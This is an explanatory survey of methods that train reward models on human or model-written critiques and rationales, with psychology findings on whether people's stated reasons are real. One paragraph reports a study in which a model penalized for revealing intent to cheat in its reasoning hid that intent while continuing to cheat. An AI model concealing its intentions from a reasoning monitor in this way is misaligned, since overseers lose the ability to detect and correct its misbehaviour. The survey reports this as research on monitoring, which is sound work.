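EnGRICH, from October 2026, turns critiques into checklists. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used a stronger language model, Qwen3.7-Max, to convert 12,000 human critiques into lists of points that a good critique of each pair should make. A smaller model then learned to write such checklists from the question and responses alone, so that it could also write them for 48,000 pairs that had only labels. Another model learned to mark whether a critique matched, missed or misstated each point. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect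 points, the score is

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose a critique gets three of five checklist points right, omits one and misstates one. It scores 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. Leaving out the misstated point would have raised the score to 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75, and getting it right would have raised it to 8 / (8 + 1) = 0.89. Misstating a point therefore lowers the score more than omitting it. But claims about anything not on the checklist don't affect the score, even if they are false.

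The reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 plus half of this score for a right one, so the three critiques would receive 1.33, 1.38 and 1.44.

The checklists also help when the reward model keeps failing. The model makes eight attempts at each pair, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If all eight verdicts are wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. EnGRICH then shows the model one failed critique with the marked checklist, but without the right answer, and asks for a revision. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the failed attempt, and the model learns to produce it without the checklist.

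Finally, the checklist writer continues to train. On pairs without human critiques, it gets a higher reward when its checklists score critiques with correct verdicts above those with incorrect ones. This step applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the checklist scores and uses only the labels.

The next table compares the rewards when a person gave four equally decisive reasons and the critique adds no others. It uses λ = 0.5 for RM-NLHF.

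| Critique | Outcome only | RM-NLHF | RC-GRPO | R-Align | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right verdict, none of the four reasons | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Right verdict, two of the four | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 or 1, depending on the judge | 1.33 |
| Right verdict, all four | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The second row matters most when people's reasons are incomplete. If the reward model reaches the right verdict by finding a real fault that no annotator mentioned, RC-GRPO and R-Align treat that verdict like a wrong one, whereas RM-NLHF and EnGRICH only withhold the bonus. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider it small in practice, because strong models mostly agreed with their references.

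### Results on unfamiliar pairs

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports the largest gains. The researchers trained two versions of each of two base models, one with outcome supervision and one with RC-GRPO, changing only the reward. They tested both versions on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which has hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Base model and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
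|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, outcome only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, RC-GRPO | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, outcome only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, RC-GRPO | 87.1 | 82.0 |

During training, the two kinds of model chose the right response about equally often. They differed on the new benchmarks, as one would expect if outcome supervision had taught shortcuts that worked on the training data but failed elsewhere. The gains were large on code, where imitating justifications had done badly. HelpSteer3's programming critiques may explain this. On mathematics, the 30-billion-parameter model did not improve.

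Outcome supervision also made the reasons worse. On HelpSteer3, a model recovered 25 per cent of human points before training, 21 per cent after outcome supervision and 37 per cent after RC-GRPO. Outcome supervision also raised the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other from 18 to 62 per cent, while RC-GRPO nearly eliminated such reasons. On creative writing, a new domain with different annotators, the model recovered 24 per cent of human points before training, 17 per cent after outcome supervision and 25 per cent after RC-GRPO, so rewarding reasons mainly prevented a decline there.

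Adding the critique reward raised the 7-billion-parameter RM-NLHF model's average score across seven benchmarks from 61.58 to 63.44 per cent, a gain of 1.9 points. Scores rose on all seven, although the human critiques came only from HelpSteer3. Wang and colleagues report a higher average of 64.81 per cent, which would make the gain 3.2 points, but that figure doesn't match the average of the model's seven scores.

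The correction also weakens their conclusion that HelpSteer3's critiques transfer well enough by themselves. They had also tried training MetaRM on pairs without human critiques, using the labels as a rough guide, and the resulting reward model averaged 63.3 per cent. They took this as a clear drop, but it is level with the corrected average.

At this size, scalar models trained without critiques still did better, and the Skywork model scored 68.7 per cent. RM-NLHF's 32-billion-parameter version scored 73.0 per cent, slightly above the 71.8 per cent of a scalar model with 70 billion parameters. However, the larger RM-NLHF model had no matching version trained without critiques, so we don't know how much the critiques contributed to its score.

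R-Align improved reasons more than verdicts. On HelpSteer3, an 8-billion-parameter model gave bad reasons for 44.6 per cent of its right verdicts after outcome supervision and 34.6 per cent after R-Align, while its accuracy was nearly the same, at 72.9 and 73.1 per cent. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose more, from 88.1 to 92.0 per cent on RewardBench 2.

### Optimizing against the reward models

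Lai and colleagues compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had nearly the same accuracy on the fixed pairs in HelpSteer3, at 74.1 and 74.7 per cent. But 40 per cent of Qwen's correct verdicts came with bad reasons, compared with 59 per cent of RRM's. The team then used each model to train a chatbot. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but the chatbot trained with Qwen kept improving on outside benchmarks, while the other's performance collapsed.

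Across the reward models they used in this way, the chatbots' average performance had a correlation of only 0.37 with the reward models' accuracy on HelpSteer3, but 0.95 with the share of pairs where both the verdict and the reasons were right. The comparison covers only a handful of reward models, most of them versions of Qwen3, and they differed in more than their reasons.

Wang and colleagues ran a best-of-n test on programming problems and checked the answers with unit tests. Without selection, the programs passed 77.1 per cent of the time.

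| Programs to choose from | Outcome only | RM-NLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| 4 | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| 8 | 75.0% | 86.0% |

With outcome supervision, having more programs to choose from made the choice slightly worse, a sign of overoptimization. With the critique reward, having more programs improved the choice. With eight programs, the critique reward scored 11 points higher than outcome supervision, a difference of 18 of the 164 problems. The gains were much smaller on mathematics, from 66.0 to 67.6 per cent, and on open-ended questions, from 4.3 to 4.6.

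Each team also trained chatbots with its reward models, and the critique rewards generally helped:

- **RM-NLHF:** the chatbot won 52 per cent of comparisons with one trained on an outcome-only reward model and lost 39 per cent. Its responses were also shorter, so length doesn't explain the wins.
- **RC-GRPO:** the score on creative writing rose from 62.0 to 69.1. On hard prompts it rose from 19.1 to 21.2, with overlapping confidence intervals.
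- **R-Align:** average performance on eight benchmarks rose from 57.6 to 59.7 with the smaller reward model and from 59.4 to 61.7 with the larger one. The smaller outcome-only model was a worse trainer than the same model before any reward training, which led to an average of 58.1.
- **EnGRICH:** the chatbot followed strict instructions, which a program can check, 87.1 per cent of the time. The figure was 84.8 per cent before this training and 83.7 per cent with outcome supervision.

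Language models judged many of these comparisons and may share some of the reward models' preferences. The results that programs checked are more convincing, but not all of them were positive. On a different test of instruction following, the chatbot scored 26.9 when trained with the smaller R-Align model, 30.3 with outcome supervision, and 32.0 before training.

### The methods on the same data

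Li and colleagues reran the main methods on their own mixture of 60,000 pairs, using two base models. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks, six of which Wang and colleagues also used.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.41 | 65.20 |
| Outcome supervision | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| RC-GRPO | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |
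| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

Imitating critiques made the Qwen model worse than no training, in line with the Nvidia result. It helped the Gemma model, but less than outcome supervision, which used no human reasons.

RM-NLHF was 0.3 points better than outcome supervision with Qwen and 0.2 points worse with Gemma, which is effectively no difference. The original paper found an advantage of 1.9 points, but it used three times as many human critiques and base models that reason at length before answering. Either difference could explain the discrepancy. So could tuning, since a new method's developers often tune it more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

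RC-GRPO nearly matched outcome supervision with a fifth of the training pairs, which makes its result more favourable than it looks. It trained on 12,000 pairs rather than 60,000 because it can use only pairs that have human reasons. Without an outcome-only model trained on the same 12,000 pairs, it isn't clear how much the reasons contributed to the result.

EnGRICH was the only method with a clear lead on both models. To find out why, Li and colleagues removed one part at a time. Dropping Keypoint-F1 from the reward lowered the average to 66.9 per cent with Qwen and 68.2 per cent with Gemma, while removing the guided revisions lowered it by only about a point. Freezing the checklist writer after it had learned from the human critiques hurt performance the most. Separate averages show that this loss appears mainly on the six benchmarks other than HelpSteer3.

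| Method | Qwen, HelpSteer3 | Qwen, other six | Gemma, HelpSteer3 | Gemma, other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome supervision | 75.2 | 64.4 | 75.8 | 66.0 |
| EnGRICH, frozen checklist writer | 77.1 | 64.4 | 77.0 | 65.0 |
| EnGRICH | 77.1 | 67.9 | 77.7 | 69.1 |

With a frozen writer, EnGRICH did slightly better than outcome supervision on HelpSteer3, the source of the human critiques, but no better on the other benchmarks. The criteria the writer had learned from people became useful elsewhere only after it had adapted to the labels of other kinds of data, such as creative writing and safety. This continued training also used the human-derived checklists for HelpSteer3 pairs, so the improvement can't be attributed to the labels alone. Still, the table is evidence against the idea that a few thousand critiques teach standards that a reward model can apply anywhere.

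EnGRICH's critiques did not closely resemble people's either. Their F1 overlap with the human reasons was 18 per cent with Qwen and 19 per cent with Gemma, up from about 15 per cent without the Keypoint-F1 reward. Some of the benefit may come from a more detailed reward, whether or not it is based on human reasons. When all eight verdicts on a pair are right, outcome supervision gives the model nothing to learn from, but a critique score still separates better attempts from worse ones.

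### From no critiques to 12,000

Li and colleagues also trained with 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 human critiques, while keeping all 60,000 pairs and their labels the same. Benchmark accuracy and the quality of the critiques and checklists improved consistently with more human critiques, and even a small number helped. Because the labels didn't change, this looks like direct evidence that human explanations help.

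However, the comparison changes both the number of human critiques and the amount of help from a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max. That model converts the critiques into checklists and supplies the example markings from which the checking model learns. With no critiques, both smaller models start without any of this training, so they lack the stronger model's help as well as the human reasons. The increases from 3,000 to 12,000 critiques have the same problem, since every extra critique brings another checklist from Qwen3.7-Max.

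The checking model was about as accurate with few critiques as with many, so any extra help from Qwen3.7-Max probably came through the checklists. A fairer baseline would have Qwen3.7-Max write checklists for the same pairs without seeing what people wrote. If those checklists worked equally well, the gain would come from the stronger model's knowledge.

### Writing a reason and using it

A reward model could learn to write approved reasons without using them to reach its verdict. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found something similar in a different kind of training. They trained a model on coding tasks and penalized it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model hid the intention but kept cheating.

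The analogy is imperfect. A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by leaving something out, but to earn a reward for its reasons, it has to find a specific fault, such as the missing product name in the advertisements. Ignoring that fault when choosing a response would then only lower its reward.

But when *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that contradicted them. Multiplying the score for the reasons by the score for the verdict corrects this by requiring both to be right, but the verdict still doesn't have to depend on the reasons. In RM-NLHF, the base models reason at length before they write the critique, and the reward applies only to the critique. By then, the model may already have made its choice for reasons the critique doesn't give.

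The chatbot experiments provide some evidence against this worry. The chatbots learned only from the reward models' verdicts, not their critiques, so they should not have improved if the better reasons had not affected the verdicts. For example, R-Align's smaller model had almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3 as its counterpart trained with outcome supervision, yet it trained a better chatbot on average, so its verdicts must have differed in ways that the benchmark did not detect.

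That shows that training on reasons changed the model's verdicts, but the verdicts might still not depend on the reasons it writes. A more direct test would be to edit a finished critique, for example by attributing a serious error to the other response, and check whether the verdict changes.

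## Whether it matters that a person wrote the explanation

In the EnGRICH scaling test, each extra human critique came with a checklist from a stronger language model, so either could have caused the gain. An experiment can separate the two only by changing who writes the explanation, or by removing the explanation and measuring how much of the gain remains.

### Descriptions by people and by programs

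Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, compared explanations by different authors in a tile game. An agent sees a four-by-four board with one red tile showing. It has to uncover the other red tiles and as few white ones as possible, so guessing the pattern early helps.

To get boards that fit human expectations, Kumar and colleagues showed people a board with one tile hidden and asked what colour the tile should be if a very simple rule had produced the board. The next person saw the board with that answer filled in and a different tile hidden. After many rounds, the researchers kept the 500 most common boards. They then trained a neural network to fill in hidden tiles on these boards and used it to generate new boards by the same procedure. The network's boards had similar statistics to the human ones,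 such as the number of red tiles, but no person had chosen their colours.

People did better on the human boards. An agent that had trained only on human boards did better on the machine-made ones, which suggests that it had learned statistical regularities and not the shapes that people see. Kumar and colleagues then gave agents a side task, which was to predict a list of numbers encoding a description of the hidden board:

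loss = game loss + c × (predicted description − actual description)²

Here c sets the weight of the side task, which is used only to shape what the network learns. The agent doesn't need a description to play.

| What the agent learned to predict | Where it did better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Machine-made boards (p < 0.0001) |
| The board itself | No significant difference (p = 0.25) |
| Text listing the row and column of every red tile | Machine-made boards (p = 0.0016) |
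| Descriptions written by people | Human boards (p < 0.0001) |
| Drawing programs made of basic moves | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |
| Drawing programs with learned commands | Human boards (p < 0.0001) |

The agent that learned from people's descriptions scored highest on human boards, but on machine-made boards it did worse than the agent with no side task (p = 0.021). The descriptions gave it a more human inductive bias, which accounts for both results.

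The last row shows that a person doesn't have to write the explanation. The programs came from DreamCoder, software that searches for short programs to draw each board. One version can save a frequently used sequence of moves as a new command, and one of these commands draws the same "U shape" that people named in their descriptions. People's descriptions and these programs are both shorter because they reuse shapes, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that this abstraction is what matters. They accept that artificial text with the right abstractions could work as well as people's.

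The evidence for the programs is a little weaker than the table suggests, because a p-value of 0.11 in one row and a tiny one in another don't establish that the two kinds of program differ. DreamCoder also learned its commands from boards that people had designed, so its training data reflected human taste. A reward model might similarly learn human concepts from preference labels, without anyone writing them down. Since reward models are meant to predict human judgements, a bias toward human concepts is probably an advantage, except where raters respond to something they can't put into words.

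### Rationales from the model in training

Language models can write reasons much more cheaply than people. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, told a language model which response had won each preference pair and asked it to explain why. They used the answers to train chatbots with DPO, which has no separate reward model. Their method splits the probability of a preference and its rationale into two factors:

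P(A beats B, rationale) = P(A beats B) × P(rationale, given that A beats B)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the rationale adds one term to the loss:

loss = DPO loss − γ log P(rationale, given the prompt and that A beats B)

The weight γ was 2 in the main experiments. This chatbot learns to explain a verdict it has already been given, whereas Nvidia's justification model had to write its reasons before its verdict. As with the side task in the tile game, the rationales can only help through the weights that the two tasks share, so they would have no effect on the preferences if separate networks computed the two terms.

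Just and colleagues also offer an argument from information theory. It limits how much worse a model can do on new pairs from the same source than on its n training pairs:

gap with rationales ≤ √[(2s²/n) × (L + δ + η)]

gap without rationales ≤ √[(2s²/n) × (L + M)]

L is the information that the trained model holds about the labels, and M is what it memorizes about particular prompts and responses beyond that. With rationales, δ limits this extra memorization, and η limits how much the rationale contains beyond the verdict. s describes how much the loss varies. With invented values of L = 2, M = 16 and δ + η = 4, the total is L + δ + η = 6 with rationales and L + M = 18 without, so rationales would give the same guarantee with a third of the pairs.

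The argument supports the method less than it appears to. It describes a model that reads the rationale before predicting the preference, but the chatbot learns to write the rationale afterwards. The argument also assumes that δ is small, which is much of what it needs to prove. And η is smallest when the rationale merely repeats the verdict, but a learner could not tell from such a rationale whether accuracy or length decided the comparison.

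The chatbots trained with rationales did need less data, though. On the Orca dataset, plain DPO won about 60 per cent of comparisons with the starting model after training on 9,000 pairs, then levelled off. DPO with rationales reached that rate after 3,000 pairs and later exceeded 66 per cent. In direct comparisons, the chatbot trained with rationales beat the plain DPO chatbot more than 60 per cent of the time on both Orca and a second dataset, UltraFeedback.

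Some of this lead may come from favoring shorter responses. GPT-4o judged the comparisons and was asked which response was more "helpful, harmless, and concise". On Orca, plain DPO's responses were more than five times as long as those of the chatbot trained with rationales. But rationales also helped on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following test that adjusts for length, where the two methods produced responses of nearly equal length. The gain on factual questions was small, at 0.8 points after training on Orca and 1.6 after training on UltraFeedback.

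### Shuffled and reversed rationales

Just and colleagues then trained chatbots on altered rationales and compared them with one trained on the originals. The chatbot trained on shuffled rationales, where each pair came with an explanation of some other pair, won less than 1 per cent of comparisons. The chatbot trained on rationales with their meaning reversed won 10 per cent and lost 87 per cent.

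The paper didn't compare these chatbots with plain DPO, but bad rationales are probably worse than none. Chatbots trained with the original rationales beat plain DPO only about 60 per cent of the time, but they beat the ones trained with bad rationales 99 per cent of the time. The content of the rationales therefore matters here, whereas for CLIP random words worked as well as descriptions. However, the size of this harm doesn't show how much a true explanation helps.

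General rationales worked faster than detailed ones. For one question about hormones, the general rationale was that the winning response answered directly while the other went into excessive detail. The detailed rationale discussed particular hormones. Just and colleagues suggest that general reasons, such as clarity or directness, carry over more easily because they recur across many pairs. For Zephyr, one of the models they tested, detailed rationales gave no advantage over plain DPO, while general ones won 55 to 58 per cent of comparisons.

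In experiments by Just and colleagues, rationales from three different small models all helped, with a slight advantage when the model in training had written its own. No person wrote these rationales, but they still rely on human concepts, because a language model explains why a response won by drawing on what it learned from human writing about clarity, relevance and accuracy. The label records only which response won, so the model supplies a likely reason, which could be wrong if the raters had an unusual one. The results show that rationales can help even when people don't write them. They don't show whether human-written rationales would have helped more, because the experiments didn't include any.

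### A reward model that reasons in its own words

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, tested how well reward models trained on model-written explanations worked on unfamiliar data. For each preference pair, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote several explanations, each ending in a verdict. They then trained the model with the DPO loss to favour explanations that led to the right verdict over those that led to the wrong one. As a control, they trained a version that named the winner without explanation.

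After training on UltraFeedback, the reasoning model, the control and a Bradley-Terry model were about equally accurate on held-out pairs, at 73 to 74 per cent. On RewardBench, the reasoning model scored 81.9 per cent and the control 78.9. The biggest difference was in safety, where the reasoning model scored 91.0 per cent and the best model without reasoning scored 81.8.

The gap was wider after training on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic. The models without reasoning did better on pairs like those in the training data, scoring about 94 per cent against the reasoning model's 90.2. But on RewardBench's reasoning questions, the reasoning model scored 87.2 per cent, the control scored 70.8, and the Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance. The Llama model had scored 76.6 per cent on these questions before this training, so training on labels alone made it worse at them.

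Extra computation explains part of these gains. The reasoning model's scores come from a majority vote over 32 judgements. After training on UltraFeedback, voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench, more than the model's 3-point lead over the control, so the two models would have been about level with a single judgement. After training on UltraInteract, voting added 4.9 points on RewardBench, much less than the 16-point lead on reasoning questions. Even without training, asking Llama to reason before its verdict raised its RewardBench score from 60.6 to 75.2 per cent. Working through the comparison therefore helps a reward model even if it hasn't learned any new reasons.

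Mahan and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate rationales that a model had written after seeing the right answer. The resulting model did as well as the main method on familiar data, but it did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench, whichever dataset it had learned from. They suspect that these rationales differed too much from what the model would write by itself, so it could reproduce them on familiar pairs but not on new ones.

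Another possibility is that a writer who knows the answer can produce a convincing justification without doing the work needed to find the answer. A reward model trained on such justifications would learn to write them but would still have to reach a verdict on its own. This could also help explain why Nvidia's justification model did badly, because annotators usually explain a choice they have already made.

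The author's skill poorly predicted how useful the rationales were. In a further test, Mahan and colleagues took the first round of rationales from different models, then trained the reward model for two more rounds on its own reasoning. In this test, the reward model only imitated reasoning that had led to the right verdict.

| Author of the first round | RewardBench, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
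|---|---|---|---|
| The same 8B Llama model | 77.3 | 77.6 | 77.1 |
| A 70B Llama model | 77.1 | 68.8 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4 | 69.6 | 75.6 | 78.3 |

GPT-4 was the strongest author, but the reward model's starting score was lowest, at 70.5, when GPT-4 wrote all the rationales. The score recovered once the reward model used its own rationales. This fits the idea that a model learns best from reasoning in its own style, but in the middle row the score fell by nearly 14 points as the model switched to its own reasoning.

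Other methods build on the same idea. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) makes training text by editing drafts written by the model being trained. *TraceForge* (2026) keeps a strong model's answer but generates new reasoning in the style of the learner's model family. If style matters this much, people's reasons may be more useful for checking a model's critiques than as text for it to copy. The more successful methods with human critiques used people's reasons for checking.

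### A similar gain without explanations

Training on explanations may help partly because they are text. In a scalar reward model, a randomly initialized scoring layer replaces the layer that predicts words. Early in training, this new layer can distort what the language model had learned. A reward model that also writes rationales must keep its language ability, which might help it on new data regardless of the rationales' content.

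Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tested the effect of a text-generation loss without explanations. Their reward model kept its word-predicting layer next to the scoring layer, and both used the same internal representation:

loss = (1 − α) × Bradley-Terry loss + α × text loss

In the simplest version, the text loss trains the model to generate the preferred responses. The next table compares this version with an ordinary reward model, three ordinary reward models combined, and a model whose internal representation stayed fixed during training. HHH-Alignment tests judgements of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot answers.

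| Training method | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **400,000 pairs** | | | |
| Fixed representation | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Three models combined | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| With text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| **40,000 pairs** | | | |
| Fixed representation | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Three models combined | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
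| With text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

With 400,000 training pairs, the text loss added 1.1 points on familiar data and 6.4 on HHH-Alignment. A model trained with the text loss on only 40,000 pairs beat an ordinary model trained on 400,000 on both unfamiliar tests. Keeping the old representation unchanged gave the lowest scores, so the model has to adapt to the preference task without losing too much of what it had already learned.

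The text loss also reduced overoptimization. Yang and colleagues used proxy reward models to pick the best of up to 405 responses, then scored the picks with a "gold" reward model trained on far more data. With 7-billion-parameter proxies, the gold score rose by 1.5 with the text loss and by 0.5 with ordinary training. When they used reinforcement learning, the gold score fell with the ordinary reward models but rose with the text loss.

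A loss on rationales is also a text loss, so the text loss itself, rather than what the rationales say, could plausibly explain some of the gains. This explanation applies most directly to comparisons between scalar and generative reward models. For example, the small Llama model that did better with human justifications than with the Bradley-Terry loss also kept generating text, while the Bradley-Terry model did not.

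Preserving language ability can't easily explain every result. The RC-GRPO and R-Align experiments compared pairs of generative models that both wrote critiques, so training probably preserved language ability in both. Just and colleagues also added rationales to ORPO, a method whose loss already trains the model to generate the preferred responses. The version with rationales won 55 per cent of comparisons and lost 43. Their shuffled rationales did great harm, so adding text does not always help.

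A better control would replace each rationale with relevant text of the same length that gives no reason, such as a neutral summary of the two responses. If this text worked as well, the gain would come from generating text about the responses, and the explanation would be unnecessary. None of these studies ran this test.

### Reasoning that people find hard to follow

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) found that explanations that were clearer to people helped models less, which suggests that explanations don't help a model by making sense to people. They trained four small language models to answer questions about events that overlap in time, using four kinds of written reasoning. The first came directly from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. GPT-4o-mini produced two more by turning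 R1's reasoning into short summaries and into explanations, and a program produced the fourth by picking out the relevant facts.

R1's own reasoning gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, while the program's correct and tidy reasoning was among the worst. A hundred people rated the texts, 25 people for each kind. They gave R1's reasoning about 3.4 out of 5 for qualities such as being easy to follow, and the program's 4.6 to 4.9. They also found R1's reasoning much more mentally demanding.

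R1's reasoning was longer than the summaries as well as harder to read. The summaries had to be under 100 words, so they may have left out steps that a small model needed. A model that learns to write longer reasoning also does more computation before it answers. The experiment shows that the text people like best isn't always the best training text, but it doesn't show that being hard to read is useful in itself.

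Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of the steps that a standard search algorithm took to solve it, and the solution. In the "swapped" version, each maze kept its correct solution but came with the record for a different maze, so the record had the same form but no longer described the maze it was paired with.

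| Training mazes and text | Tree-like mazes | Open caves |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-like, solution only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Tree-like, correct records | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Tree-like, swapped records | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Cave-like, correct records | 40.8% | 62.1% |
| Cave-like, swapped records | 45.8% | 95.4% |

Tree-like mazes have no loops. The open caves came from a different generator than the cave-like mazes used in training, so they tested every model on unfamiliar data. The swapped records had nothing to do with the maze, but they worked far better than no records and often better than correct ones. Swapping only some of the records lowered accuracy at first, but accuracy recovered as the proportion rose. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness.

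This seems to conflict with the harm done by shuffled rationales, but the two experiments used the text differently. The maze model writes a record before its solution, which gives it more steps of computation, and it can learn to ignore the record's content. Just and colleagues' chatbot doesn't write a rationale before it responds, so shuffled rationales give it no extra computation and can affect its responses only through the shared weights.

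Text in the wrong form can also be worse than none. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) tested a model that carries out tasks on websites. The model succeeded 41.5 per cent of the time after training on another model's full reasoning and 33.6 per cent with the reasoning removed. Cutting each piece of reasoning off at 500 characters reduced success to 31.0 per cent, and cutting it off at 250 reduced it to 26.8 per cent, probably because the model learned to stop partway through its reasoning.

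The explanations that help a small model may differ from the ones people like to read. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models part of a stronger model's reasoning and checked whether they could finish the problem. Of the 12 stronger models, one of the wordiest, averaging 5,716 tokens (words or pieces of words), ranked second in usefulness. The most concise, averaging 686 tokens, ranked seventh. The most accurate ranked eleventh, perhaps because it skipped steps that a weaker model needs. The weak models read this reasoning but didn't train on it. Still, the result suggests that a tedious explanation with every step can be more useful than an elegant one with gaps.

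Good answers don't guarantee good explanations either. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined medical models trained on another model's reasoning. Their answers improved but their written reasoning got worse, even on questions they answered correctly both before and after training. Outcome supervision had a similar effect on the critiques that reward models write.

These experiments mostly used problems with one correct answer, where written reasoning can serve as working space. An explanation of a preference has another purpose, which is to show the learner which of several rules the rater had in mind. A swapped record can give a model time to compute, but it can't show the rater's rule. An improvement in a reward model that writes before its verdict is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the model has learned people's reasons.

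### Teaching an assistant why

Anthropic has studied a related question by training its assistant models directly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This nearly eliminated misbehaviour in a test where the models themselves faced fictional dilemmas, a very different task from giving advice. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how the model should act and why. Training on examples resembling the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

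This supports the idea that training on reasons can generalize to situations where training on examples of good behaviour doesn't. But the kinds of training also differed in other ways, so the reasons may not account for the whole effect. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, cautioned in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

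## Whether people's stated reasons are their real ones

Methods that train on reasons usually assume that a person's stated reason decided their choice. ReCouPLe requires the stated reason to account for the preference, and the methods built on HelpSteer3's critiques reward a model for making the same points as the annotators. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1970s, mostly with everyday choices, such as between stockings, faces or jams.

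Asking annotators to explain their choice can change which response they pick, for better or worse. Their explanation can also be wrong about why they picked it. A changed choice affects every reward model trained on the labels, while a wrong explanation affects only those that also learn from the explanations.

### Causes that people don't mention

Nisbett and Wilson (1977, *Telling More Than We Can Know*) asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly.

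In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", then had to name a detergent. Memorizing such pairs raised the average frequency of the intended answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe what causes their choices, but infer a plausible cause and report that. Their reports are therefore right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. By this account, an annotator who chose a response for its accuracy would probably say so, but one who chose it for its position on the screen would not. In a later review, *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn consider this lack of access more common than people hiding unwelcome thoughts from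 themselves. If so, asking annotators to be honest won't help much.

In a third study, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students found them attractive in the warm version and irritating in the cold one. Those who saw the cold version insisted that these traits had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had made the traits seem irritating. Annotators who provide separate ratings for reward models to learn might similarly rate a response as more correct because they like it. This could partly explain why correctness and helpfulness ratings were so closely correlated in HelpSteer2.

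Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about their own reasons. Their studies show that such errors happen, but can't show how often people make them when explaining ordinary choices.

### Defending a choice they did not make

The stocking study shows that position influenced the group, but not which shoppers it influenced. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to catch individuals giving a false reason. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person why they had chosen it.

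Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time, and at most 26 per cent when their later reports are included. Some of their reasons applied only to the face they had not chosen, such as dark hair when the person had picked a blonde woman. Other reasons fitted the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman praised her smile.

Independent raters found no difference in detail, emotion or confidence between the reasons people gave for swapped choices and the reasons they gave for real ones. A developer therefore can't pick out the true reasons by looking for confident, detailed writing, though the reasons given for real choices may still be true.

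Other researchers have found the same effect, called choice blindness, though its size depends on how they measure it. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, people in Singapore typed their reasons and noticed 16.9 per cent of swaps at once. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents reported about 10 per cent of swaps at once but more than half when asked later, so some may have noticed and kept quiet. Children choosing between toys noticed at least half the swaps at once.

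Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with the kind of task that produces preference data. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. For four of the pairs, the page that asked them to justify their choice showed the response they had rejected and described it as the one they had selected. They objected to only 9 per cent of the 200 swaps. One person had picked a response that linked Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the swapped response, which called Lucifer itself a planet, as "specific and accurate".

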